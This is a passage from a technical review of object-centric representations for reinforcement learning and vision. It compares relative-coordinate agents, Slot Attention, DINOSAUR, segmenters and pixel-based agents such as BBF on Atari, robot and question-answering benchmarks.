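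| Agent | Score | Lost when the picture shifted | Lost when the game changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, screen coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |

When given screen coordinates, the simple network also did worse than the agent that learned from pixels, so the poor result was not specific to the transformer. The form in which these agents received object positions mattered more than finding the objects.

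The transformer benefited much more from relative coordinates than the simple network did. It can apply what it learns about one cauldron in *Asterix* to the next, while the simple network has separate weights for each place in the object list. Relative coordinates raised the transformer's mean score in that game from 10,848 to 213,542, but the simple network's only from 1,226 to 1,265. An agent seems to need to reuse what it learns across both positions and objects to benefit much there. Derstroff and colleagues note that a few games such as *Asterix* account for most of the difference between the two networks' gains.

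The advantage over pixels is also uneven. By mean score, the pixel agent beat ORBiT in eight of the 13 games and tied with it in *Freeway*. Some of ORBiT's losses were narrow, such as 90 to 92 in *Boxing*, but its wins were large, such as 7,985 to 1,149 in *Gopher* and 18 to −6 in *Tennis*. An average over all the games can so favour ORBiT even though it lost most of them.

It loses on all three maze games, *Alien*, *Amidar* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, possibly because the object list leaves out the walls. The data is perfect only for the things that the tool's designers counted as objects.

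In *Pong*, the transformer scored 18 with screen coordinates but 13 with relative ones, which omit the player's own position. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the game is harder without absolute positions.

### What the shifted pictures test

For the test in the third column, Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture by trimming part of its empty border. This didn't change relative positions, so agents with relative coordinates received exactly the same inputs as before. Their small losses reflect chance differences between games. The result confirms that the method works as the mathematics guarantees, but it isn't independent evidence that these agents understand the game better.

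The pixel agent's 88% loss is more surprising, since convolution assumes translation invariance. But in a standard network of this kind, the convolutional layers feed into fully connected layers, which don't make that assumption. The network can therefore recognise a ball in a new place and still fail to choose the right action there.

In another test, shuffling the list of objects made no difference to either transformer, but the simple network lost between 85% and 93% of its score, whichever coordinates it used. Relative coordinates protect an agent against shifts but not reordering, while treating the objects as a set does the reverse.

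The last column covers ten games with one change each, such as an invisible opponent in *Pong* or ice floes in new places in *Frostbite*. Relative coordinates greatly improved the object-based agents in these games, but only to about the level of the pixel agent. Both kinds of agent did badly in a new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, where ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466.

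### Tag and Foosball

The Atari experiments test only shifts, because R has no effect in them. To test rotation, Derstroff and colleagues built Tag, a simple game in a square arena 10 units wide. The player steers towards a fleeing target and catches it by coming within 1 unit. The arena also contains two fixed landmarks and five distractors, which differ from the target only in type.

Suppose the player is at (2, 3) and faces east, with the target at (5, 3). The difference is (3, 0), so the target is 3 units straight ahead. In another scene, the player is at (6, 1) and faces north, with the target at (6, 4). The difference is (0, 3), which R rotates by 90 degrees to (3, 0). The correct action is the same in both scenes, and so is the target position that the network receives.

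Switching from absolute to relative coordinates raised the transformer's catches in 500 steps from 1.8 to 22.4, and the simple network's from 5.6 to 21.6. The simple network did nearly as well as the transformer in Tag, where only one object matters, so the transformer's advantage seems to depend on the game. ORBiT also made about 22 catches with zero to ten distractors, though it had always trained with five.

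Results in Tag also depended heavily on the anchor. ORBiT still made 20.7 catches with the target as the anchor, but 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark, both below the result for absolute coordinates. The mathematical guarantee holds for any anchor, so it can't alone explain this difference. Moving the whole arena doesn't change positions relative to a landmark, but the landmark never moves within the arena, so the same chase in two different corners still produces two different inputs. Relative coordinates help when the anchor is the object whose surroundings determine the right action, and a person has to know the game well enough to choose it.

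In Foosball, a simulated game of table football, the agent controls four rods that slide and turn. Because the agent has eleven figures rather than a single player, Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball as the anchor. Each agent learned by playing against itself for about 6.6 billion steps. Out of 50,000 goals in each pairing, ORBiT conceded 73 to the same transformer with absolute coordinates and 330 to a simple network that received the positions of the rods and the ball. The simple network conceded 3,895 to the transformer with absolute coordinates. As in the Atari games, a list of objects in absolute coordinates was worse than a plainer input.

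The foosball results show that the method can also work for fast, continuous movements. But all the opponents came from the same experiment, so the scores don't measure how well ORBiT would play against a person or a purpose-built program.

Giving the network the offset between every pair of objects, as in a graph network, provides the same invariance without the need to choose an anchor. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Derstroff and colleagues didn't test this approach, and they left the automatic choice of an anchor to later research. They also assumed a perfect object detector throughout, so their results don't show how quickly the benefit would shrink if the agent had to find the objects in pixels.

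### Games that change after training

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced the software that creates the altered Atari games. The games' source code is not openly available, so the software changes values in the game's memory, such as an object's colour, position or visibility. Researchers train an agent on the original game and test it on an altered one. Many alterations make the game easier, so a player who understood the original should do at least as well.

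Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, used these games to test a compromise between pixels and object lists. Their method blanks out everything in the image except the objects, which they located with a tool that reads the game's memory. One version keeps each object's appearance, another replaces every object with a white box, and a third puts each type of object in a separate image. An ordinary convolutional network receives the masked images. The table compares three of the masks with pixels and with a list of object properties in screen coordinates.

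| Input | *Boxing* | Fighters recoloured | *Pong* | Opponent sometimes stops | *Freeway* | All cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96 | −2 | 21 | −4 | 32 | 7 |
| Objects as they look | 97 | 77 | 21 | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| White boxes | 99 | 96 | 21 | 11 | 33 | 0 |
| One image per type | 99 | 99 | 21 | 12 | 33 | 8 |
| List of properties | 100 | 100 | 21 | −21 | 30 | 0 |

Changing only the colours reduced the pixel agent's *Boxing* score from near-perfect to slightly worse than a draw. Agents given white boxes scored almost the same as before, because their input never contained the colours. Like the shifted-picture test, this one favours agents whose input lacks the information that changed.

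In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball is moving away from it. This revealed which agents had relied on the opponent's paddle, and the agent with the list of properties lost every point. Perfect object data therefore doesn't stop an agent from relying on the wrong object. Blüml and colleagues argue that convolution helped the agents with masks because it favours patterns among nearby pixels, and the ball is next to the player's paddle when it bounces.

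Relative coordinates may help for a similar reason. When Derstroff and colleagues made the *Pong* opponent invisible, the scores of both agents with screen coordinates fell from 18 to about −20, while both agents with relative coordinates kept their scores. A player has to bring the difference in height between the ball and its own paddle to zero, and relative coordinates give that difference directly.

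Nothing helped much when the cars in *Freeway* stopped at the edge of the screen, even though this makes the road trivial to cross. *Frostbite* agents also failed when the ice floes stopped moving. One deep Q-network's score fell from 2,409 to 41, and another's from 3,613 to 0. These agents had apparently learned actions that fit the usual pattern of movement, rather than that cars are dangerous or that floes are safe to stand on. Masks can stop an agent from depending on irrelevant visual details, but they don't supply knowledge of how the game works.

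Blanking out the background can also do harm. In *Riverraid*, the player flies along a river, which the masks removed from the picture. The agents still learned to play, presumably because they learned the river's course from experience. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the river with a straight one, the score of the agent with white boxes fell from 8,077 to 2,705. The pixel agent, which could see the new banks, fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. Treating riverbanks as background assumes that the agent doesn't need to see them, which was wrong in this game.

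Derstroff and colleagues found that their pixel agent lost only 7% in altered games, which seems to conflict with these collapses. But that average depends heavily on which changes the experimenters chose, so it doesn't measure how robust an agent is in general. Their ten changes included hidden opponents and displaced objects but few changes of colour, and the pixel agent kept its full score of 32 in their own version of *Freeway* with stopped cars.

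In the comparison on 15 altered Atari games, people adapted better than any of the agents. Agents of every type took shortcuts like the one in *Pong*, though object-based agents adapted better than pixel agents. The gap between people and object-based agents must come from something that a list of objects leaves out, such as an understanding of what each object does.

Agents can be given both object masks and raw pixels. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that this combination made agents more robust and more sample-efficient than pixels alone. Davidson and Lake had used the same combination in *Frostbite*, where it improved the final score but not the first day of learning.

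### Human-level scores from two hours of pixels

While these researchers were adding object data, others made pixel agents far more sample-efficient without it. They measured progress on the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step covers four frames, so at 60 frames per second the agent gets about 111 minutes of play per game. This roughly matches the practice time of the professional tester whose scores define human level, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

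*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to exceed the human mean and median under this limit. This model-based agent compresses each image into a vector, learns to predict how the vector will change after each action, and searches through possible futures before it acts. Nothing in the vector has to correspond to an object. DQN had reached a similar mean on these games, 2.20, but with 500 times as much data.

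Schwarzer and colleagues then reached human level with a model-free agent called BBF. Their network was much larger than earlier ones and trained on each experience many times, with eight updates for every step of play. This would normally make a network fit its early experience too closely, so they regularly reset its final layers and moved the earlier layers halfway back towards random weights. The network also learned to predict its own future internal representations, which gave it something to learn from when there was no reward.

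| Agent | Year | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.904 | 1.160 | 14 of 26 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 | not given |

The figures for BBF come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which also gives BBF's interquartile mean as 1.045. The figures in the last row come from *EfficientZero V2* (2024).

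Pixel agents are still improving. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. The team used only two updates per step to save computing time, so both scores are below BBF's published one. A single BBF network of about the same total size scored 0.72, so extra capacity didn't help by itself.

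"Human level" on this benchmark refers to an average across games. BBF still scores below the human score in more than half of the games, but very high scores in easy games such as *Breakout* and *Boxing* raise its mean. Feigenbaum and colleagues also point out that the benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Knowing that a key is an object worth reaching may help most in those games.

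Even so, these agents are strong evidence against the claim that a network needs object data to learn quickly. ORBiT had perfect object data and took 40 million frames to reach a score of 1.10, while BBF took 400,000 frames of pixels to reach 1.045. This suggests that the learning method can matter more than the input, but it doesn't show that pixels are better than objects, because the two sets of games differ and PPO is not designed for sample efficiency. A pixel-based agent also did better on *Frostbite*. After about the same amount of play, Davidson and Lake's Rainbow averaged nearly 10,000 points from pixels, while ORBiT averaged 261 from perfect object data, although details of the two set-ups differ.

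The pixel agents' scores measure how efficiently they learn a game, but they don't measure transfer, because each network played the same game it trained on. A network can reach human level in two hours and still depend on the colour of the fighters or the movement of the opponent's paddle. None of these experiments tested EfficientZero or BBF on altered games or gave either agent object data, so they don't show whether an agent that already learns quickly from pixels would benefit from a list of objects.

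## Agents that must find objects in pixels

Outside a simulator, an agent has to find objects in images, usually without labels. A common approach is to pretrain a slot network on unlabelled images and give the agent the network's slots instead of pixels. This can fail if the slots don't match the objects, or if the agent can't use the slots even when they do match.

### How Slot Attention works

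The standard method comes from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each of which also encodes its position. Each slot then starts as a random vector drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. Without this randomness, the slots would start identical, receive identical updates and never represent different things. Because all slots share one distribution and one set of weights, any slot can represent any object, and a user can add slots after training.

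Next, the method scores how well each location i matches each slot j:

M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D

Here x_i is the feature vector at location i, s_j is the slot, and k and q are learned maps that turn both into vectors of length D. The scores then become shares:

a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

The attention weights at each location sum to one across the slots, so slots compete for pixels: when one slot gains attention at a location, the others lose it. Ordinary attention normalises across locations instead, so each slot's weights would not depend on the others', and several slots could attend to the same object. When Locatello and colleagues tried this, the results were much worse.

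Each slot then takes an average of the features, weighted by its shares:

u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij

The function v is another learned map. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old vector to produce a new vector, and the process repeats, usually three times.

Suppose an image has two locations, one on a key and one on a door, and there are two slots, A and B. By chance, the key scores 2 with A and 0 with B, while the door scores 0 with A and 1 with B. Slot A then gets 88% of the key's attention and 27% of the door's, so its average is 77% key and 23% door, while slot B's is 14% key and 86% door. In the next round, a trained network will usually match A more closely to the key and B to the door, so the initial difference grows and the slots divide the image between them.

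The network learns by reconstructing images, without being given a definition of an object. A decoder draws each slot separately, as a picture and a mask that marks where the picture should count, and combines the masked pictures into one image. Training reduces the squared difference between this image and the original. Locatello and colleagues stress that the method doesn't distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by region of the image. It groups by object only if that helps with the training task.

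Slot Attention helps separate objects in simple computer-generated scenes. On images of up to six plain solids, its object masks scored 98.8 on a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 100 is a perfect one. With an ordinary network in place of Slot Attention, the score was 60.4. When given extra slots, the trained Slot Attention network could also separate the objects in scenes of up to ten.

But the method sometimes found the wrong solution. On a set of Tetris-like shapes, one training run out of five cut the images into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of their average. When they turned a set of coloured shapes into white shapes on black, the score fell from 91.3 to 69.4, but removing the colour from the scenes of solids made almost no difference. The method also encodes absolute positions, so it lacks the built-in translation invariance of Derstroff and colleagues'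 relative coordinates.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Slot Attention does poorly on realistic images. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) tested it on computer-generated scenes with scanned household objects and detailed backgrounds, and the method's masks were about as good as dividing the picture into regular blocks. The paper suggests that a network can quickly reduce its pixel reconstruction error by matching colours, which reveals the objects only if each has its own colour.

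The remedy, a method called DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention but changes what the slots must reconstruct. A second network, DINO, has already learned from a large set of unlabelled photographs to describe each patch of an image by a feature vector. These vectors vary much less within an object than pixels do. If h is the set of DINO features for an image and y is the decoder's reconstruction of them from the slots, training minimises

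‖y − h‖²

Two control experiments show that finding objects depends more on the reconstruction target than on the network's starting weights. A network that started from DINO's features but was trained to reconstruct pixels produced striped masks. When the target was DINO features, a network with random starting weights found objects about as well as one with a pretrained encoder. Much of the bias towards objects therefore comes from training DINO, a general-purpose network, on photographs. Even simple clustering of DINO's features, without slots, separated objects better than the original Slot Attention did.

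DINOSAUR was the first method of this kind to work on unrestricted photographs without labels, but its masks were rough. On a standard set of everyday scenes, the average overlap between an object's true outline and its best mask was only about 32%.

The slots also split and merge objects. The designer fixes their number in advance, often at seven. If the scene contains three objects, the spare slots may divide one of them into parts, and if it contains twelve, some slots must hold several. With a transformer decoder, DINOSAUR tended to put similar objects into a single slot, while a simpler decoder kept them apart better. An agent that has to dodge two creatures needs the position of each, so one slot for both is a serious error. Among later methods, *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed number of slots, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) deals with merging slots.

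### Five tasks for a slot-based agent

Yoon and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether pretrained slots help reinforcement learning. Four of their five tasks used a two-dimensional world of coloured shapes, kept simple so that poor slots wouldn't distort the comparison. Depending on the task, the agent, a red ball, had to reach a blue square without touching anything else, push the blue square to a marked area, find the one object that had no duplicate, or find the one with a unique colour or shape. In the fifth task, a simulated robot finger had to touch a blue cube before any other object.

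Each agent trained for 2 million steps with PPO, the standard method that Derstroff and colleagues also used. Yoon and colleagues averaged three training runs, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. The slot networks had already trained on a million images of scattered shapes, and the step counts don't include that training.

Slots gave no clear advantage in reaching the blue square. Most agents succeeded more than 80% of the time, including one with an ordinary convolutional network that learned from reward alone. Only the agents whose pretrained representation was a single vector for the whole image did badly.

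Most of the slot models failed at pushing. The exception was SLATE, a variant of Slot Attention with a transformer decoder, which succeeded about 79% of the time, roughly as often as an agent with perfect object data. The ordinary convolutional network did about as well and needed less experience.

On both comparison tasks, agents with slots from SLATE or Slot Attention did about as well as an agent with perfect object data, while agents with patches or a single vector mostly failed. These tasks require an agent to compare every object with every other, because the target changes from one episode to the next.

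Yoon and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the network that reads SLATE's slots. They used either a transformer, which relates each slot to the others, or a plain network. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded.

| Task | Transformer | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the blue square | 0.985 | 0.9 |
| Push the blue square | 0.787 | 0.03 |
| Find the unique object | 0.979 | 0.238 |
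| Find the unique property | 0.98 | 0.229 |

Both agents received the same kind of slots, so separate objects were of little use in the harder tasks without a mechanism for relating them. The plain network may have struggled partly because the slots start out random, so their order can change from image to image. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled a list of perfect object data, their plain network also lost most of its score. But the plain network given slots still picked out the blue square in 90% of episodes, so the changing order didn't make the slots unreadable.

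A mechanism for relations wasn't enough by itself either. Agents that gave patches to a transformer succeeded in only about 22% of the episodes with a unique object. This result is weaker evidence against patches in general, because the pretrained patches were 16 pixels wide in images only 64 pixels wide. One patch could contain parts of two objects, and an object about 10 pixels wide could lie across four patches. The patch network had also trained only on the benchmark's simple shapes, not on a large collection of photographs.

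The next test replaced one or both of the familiar shapes (squares and triangles) with shapes the agents had never seen. The figures are success rates for finding the unique object.

| Input | Familiar shapes | One new shape | Two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect object data | 0.933 | 0.373 | 0.213 |
| Slot Attention | 0.937 | 0.740 | 0.573 |
| SLATE | 0.950 | 0.557 | 0.447 |
| Patches | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.257 |

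Slots transferred better than perfect data because the data identified each shape by an arbitrary number, so the agent could learn nothing about a new shape from its number. A slot contains information about how the object looks, so two stars can have similar slots even if the agent has never seen a star. Learned objects can therefore be more useful than perfect labels when the labels leave out appearance.

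Slots also helped more when scenes contained more objects. With four objects on the screen, SLATE and the ordinary convolutional network both reached the blue square about 98% of the time. With six, SLATE succeeded 95% of the time and the convolutional network 75%. In the robot task, which also has a fixed target, SLATE learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the convolutional network, even though its slots sometimes mixed objects and didn't capture the finger accurately. That test didn't compare slots with patches, so it shows only that slots were better than a single vector for the whole image.

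### Robot arms and more objects

Most of Yoon and colleagues' slot models failed at pushing, but Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained an agent to push several objects successfully in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*. In their simulated task, a robot arm has to arrange objects on a table to match a picture of the goal. They used particles instead of slots. Each particle is a vector that describes the position and appearance of a small part of the image. A transformer relates the particles to one another and to those of the goal picture, so the agent can, for example, move one object before another when the task requires it.

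After training with three objects, the agent could do similar tasks with more than ten. A transformer can take in the extra objects because, like a graph network, it uses the same weights for every particle. Haramati and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for this kind of generalisation. The experiment only increased the number of objects, so it doesn't show that the agent could handle objects that interact in new ways.

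Two studies from 2025 tested whether object-centric representations make robots more robust. In May, Chapin, Machado and colleagues compared slots with dense features and with single vectors for the whole image in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*. They used simulated and real robots, and changed the lighting, the textures and the number of distracting objects after training. Policies based on slots generalised better to these changes than policies based on the other two, even when the slot network had not been trained on the robot's tasks.

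*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandréa and Chen, June) varied the positions, colours and shapes of objects, along with the background, in simulated scenes. One established slot method held up better in the most complex scenes than several networks that represent the image as a whole. This second study tested only one slot method, so it can't show whether slots in general have the advantage, but its result agrees with the first study's.

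A robot grasping or moving one object doesn't obviously need to compare many objects, unlike an agent in Yoon and colleagues' comparison tasks. Slots probably help because the robot can easily ignore a slot for a distracting object, whereas a change in the background can alter every number in a single vector for the whole scene.

### Seven slots against 256 patches

The most careful comparison between slots and strong dense features tests question answering about images rather than control. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network can answer questions about objects whose combination of properties is new to it. In one of its three artificial worlds, an object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, giving 192 possible objects. The test used 20% of these, and training used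 80%, 40% or 20% of the 192. For example, a network might learn about small cubes and leather spheres, but have to answer questions about a small leather cube.

The dense features came from DINOv2, a successor to DINO, which describes each image with 256 patch vectors. The slots came from a DINOSAUR network that reconstructed those features from only seven vectors. A transformer then read the question along with either the patches or the slots, and chose an answer. Kapl and colleagues used one transformer with two layers and another with five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about new combinations in the world with 192 objects.

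| Input and reader | Trained on 80% of objects | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, small reader | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots, small reader | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| Patches, larger reader | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots, larger reader | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| True properties, larger reader | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
| Question only, larger reader | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

The largest advantage for slots, 12.3 points, came in one world with the small reader and the middle training set. In the same world, patches were 2.9 points ahead with the larger reader and the most varied training data. In the other two worlds, slots gained at most 1.6 points with the small reader, and with the larger one they ranged from 3.5 points behind patches to 0.4 ahead. Slots built from a second vision network, SigLIP2, also beat that network's patches with the small reader in all three worlds.

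The larger reader still made mistakes when it was given the true properties of the objects in view. After training on only 20% of the objects, it scored 76.2%, although it answered nearly every question about familiar combinations correctly. Some of the errors therefore come from what the reader learns, and finding objects more accurately wouldn't remove them.

### Making the comparison fair

Besides representing objects, slots are easier to process in this test because there are only seven vectors instead of 256. Kapl and colleagues therefore added a layer, trained along with the reader, that compressed the patches to seven vectors. With the small reader and the middle training set, these compressed patches scored 54.1%, below the full set of patches and 17 points below the slots. Grouping the patches into seven clusters with a standard algorithm scored 49.8%. A shorter input alone was therefore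 not enough to produce the slots' advantage.

They also did the reverse and expanded the seven slots to 256 vectors, which usually made the answers worse. In these tests, the extra layer made the inputs from both sources the same size, so the reader needed the same amount of computation for either one.

The other comparison was between scores after equal amounts of computation. Reading 256 patches takes about four times as much computation per training step as reading seven slots. In a world of toy vehicles with the most varied training data, patches needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots' best score, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. With the least varied data, patches still hadn't caught up after three times the computation.

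Kapl and colleagues varied the number of training images from about 1,000 to 40,000. Slots did better than patches with few images. Patches generally overtook slots only when the network reading the representations was larger and had plenty of varied data. This is direct evidence that slots can improve sample efficiency, at least for the network that reads them.

The computing budgets cover only the reader, not the training of the slot networks. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot network on the images of each dataset but used DINOv2 as it was, so the slots were already adapted to each artificial world before the reader was trained on any questions. Training the slot network could cancel out the saving in computation for someone who needs only one reader, but it makes little difference to someone who will train many on the same kind of scene.

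### Real photographs and language models

Slots did worse when they were fed to a large language model. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots or patches to language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained them in the same way and tested them with questions about real photographs. Patches scored higher in most tests. With one 7-billion-parameter model, patches scored 63.1% on general questions, compared with 56.8% for the best slots. When the model had to locate an object from a description, the scores were 67.4% and 45.1%. Larger language models tended to benefit more from patches than from slots.

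This fits Kapl and colleagues' results, where the larger reader also made better use of patches. A capable reader can identify objects in the patches without slots and benefit from details that the slots lose. Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 hardly improved the answers, so a shortage of slots doesn't explain the gap.

To find where information was lost, Dey and colleagues kept the masks that a slot network had found but replaced each slot with the average of the DINOv2 patches inside its mask. For FT-DINO, a fine-tuned version of DINOSAUR, this raised a simple classifier's accuracy at naming the object from 49% to 61%. They concluded that encoding slots destroys information.

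But ordinary DINOSAUR scored about 63% with or without the same replacement. Unlike ordinary DINOSAUR, FT-DINO also retrains the underlying vision network on a fairly small set of photographs. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) suggests that this retraining can make the features less general. The retraining seems to explain FT-DINO's loss better than the use of slots does, although ordinary DINOSAUR's slots also did worse than the full set of patches.

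These results appear to conflict with the robot studies, in which slots transferred better than dense features, but the tasks differ. A question about a photograph may concern any detail, so discarding information hurts accuracy. A robot picking up a cup needs information only about the cup and a few obstacles, and discarding the rest may help it keep working when the tablecloth changes. Dey and colleagues tested only still images and left video and physical tasks to later research.

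### Have segmenters solved the problem?

All these slot networks have to discover objects without labels. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that this is no longer the main problem, because segmenters have largely solved it. A segmenter is a network that learns to outline the objects in an image from examples that are already outlined. On crowded artificial scenes that neither segmenter had trained on, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) scored 69.7 for how well its masks overlapped with the objects, a smaller segmenter called HQES scored 63.8, and FT-DINO scored 29.9. SAM had trained on 11 million images, but HQES had used only 151,000, so the difference doesn't depend on an enormous dataset.

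Segmenters also don't need a fixed number of slots. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop competing to separate objects and instead find out what separated objects are good for. They point out that researchers often promise better sample efficiency without testing it.

The paper's own test concerned misleading backgrounds. In the Waterbirds image set, for instance, a classifier may rely on the water behind a bird instead of the bird. The method cut out each object with its mask, placed it on grey and gave it to CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. It then had to choose one cut-out as the subject of the picture. The table shows accuracy in percent with HQES masks. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it covers only the group of images on which the classifier did worst.

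| What CLIP received | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 83.6 | 91.9 | 87.2 |
| The cut-out chosen without the answer | 86.8 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| The cut-out chosen with the answer | 96.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 |

The last row uses the correct label to choose the cut-out that CLIP is most likely to classify correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues say that nobody could use this in practice, and intend it as a measure of how good the masks are. Without the label, most of the gain on Waterbirds disappears, and the method does worse than using the whole image on ImageNet-9. The masks are good enough, but choosing the relevant object is still difficult.

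An agent must also work out which objects matter to its task. A perfect segmenter would outline the key in a game and every brick in the wall behind it, without indicating which to fetch. Patch-based language models have trouble with this too. When Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph that a question didn't mention, two such models judged which objects were present more accurately, improving from 80.5% to 81.7% in one and from 78.7% to 81.9% in the other.

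One reply to Rubinstein and colleagues is that accurate object masks don't guarantee useful representations. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* found that scores for finding objects poorly predicted how well a model could answer questions using its slots. FT-DINO is among the best slot methods at finding objects, but ordinary DINOSAUR answered general questions better. Masks still matter when the features are equally good. Dey and colleagues replaced both methods' slots with averaged DINOv2 patch features and got better answers with FT-DINO's more accurate masks.

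Segmentation and representation may also be less separate than the cut-out method implies by outlining an object with one network and then describing it with another. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) studies the representation of the object that forms inside the segmenter while it produces the outline.

Another objection is that using segmenters leaves open the original question of how a learner could discover objects without being shown them. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no reason to forbid labels when they are available, and that infants don't learn from unlabelled still pictures either, since they also have motion and depth. This reply is sound for engineering, but as an account of how infants learn, it supports using only motion and depth, because infants aren't given object outlines.

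Kapl and colleagues' results provide the evidence for sample efficiency that was said to be missing, though they didn't compare slots with a segmenter. Rubinstein and colleagues tested only the classification of still images. An agent also has to recognise the same object from frame to frame and learn how it affects others, and better outlines in each frame don't give it either ability.

*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) gives a reinforcement learning agent a segmenter. A text-guided detector finds things that match a list of written prompts, and SAM outlines them. A transformer then processes the segments, whose number can vary from step to step, and learns from reward which ones to attend to. This partly avoids the problem of choosing the right object, because the prompts narrow down the candidates and the transformer learns to select among them.

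On simulated robot tasks with strong changes to the scene's appearance, SegDAC roughly doubled the performance of earlier methods in the hardest setting, and it needed no more experience than they did. But its agent began with knowledge that Yoon and colleagues' agents lacked, because the segmenter had learned from millions of images what objects look like, and the person who wrote the prompts had decided which objects to look for.

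## Planning with object-based world models

Yoon and colleagues' agents based each action directly on their slots. An agent can also learn how objects move, then plan by predicting how its actions will affect them. Its world model takes the current slots and an action and returns the next slots. Other world models predict a grid of patches or a single vector for the whole scene.

### Planning to push a block

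In PushT, the most common test, a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block across a flat surface until the scene matches a goal picture. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a success if the pusher and block are less than 20 pixels out of place in total and the block is within 20 degrees of the right angle.

Their agent first turns the current picture into four slots of 128 numbers each. Ideally, these represent the pusher, the block, the marked target and the background. It encodes the goal picture in the same way. The planner then draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 steps long. For each sequence, the world model predicts the slots five steps ahead, treats that prediction as the new state, and predicts again until it reaches the end. The score is the distance between the final prediction and the goal:

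J = (1/K) Σ_k ‖ẑ_k − z_k‖²

K is the number of slots, ẑ_k is the predicted content of slot k, and z_k is its content in the goal picture. Lower scores are better. In each of 30 rounds, the planner keeps the 30 best sequences and draws 300 new ones similar to them. One plan therefore requires testing 9,000 sequences, which takes 45,000 predictions.

Suppose there are two slots, each containing only a position, and each action moves the pusher one square. The pusher is at (1, 4) and the block at (3, 4). The goal picture shows them at (5, 4) and (6, 4). Four moves right push the block into place and score 0. Two moves right and two up leave the pusher at (3, 6) and the block at (4, 4), which scores (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. One move up and three right take the pusher past the block to (4, 5), which scores (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5. The third sequence beats the second without touching the block, because the pusher's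 position counts as much as the block's in the score.

In model predictive control, the usual version of this loop, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again. Nazirjonov and colleagues' agent carries out all 25 steps before it replans.

### What objects could add, and what they can't fix

A slot-based state is much smaller than a patch-based one. The main patch-based alternative is *DINO-WM* (2024), which predicts the features that the pretrained network DINOv2 computes for each patch. It can plan routes from the same starting picture to different goal pictures. It describes a picture with 196 patches of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 numbers in total, while four slots of 128 numbers contain 512. A transformer also compares every vector with every other, which makes 38,416 comparisons for the patches of one picture and 16 for the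 slots. The smaller state therefore saves computation on each prediction, which matters when a plan takes 45,000 of them.

Objects could also let the model reuse its interaction rules, as a graph network does. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses this as a rule for each object. Leaving out random noise, it is

d_i′ = f(d_i, c_i, a) + Σ_j g(d_i, d_j, c_j)

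Here d_i is what changes about object i, such as its position, c_i is what stays the same, such as its mass, and a is the action. The function f predicts how the object moves by itself, and g adds the effect of another object. The sum includes only the objects affecting object i at that moment, so it leaves out a cup at the far end of the table.

The agent plans in terms of interactions. To move a kettle to the stove, it first aims for contact between the arm and the kettle, then between the kettle and the stove. On simulated robot tasks, it learned policies from less experience and generalised better than agents with other world models. However, it relied on pretrained vision networks.

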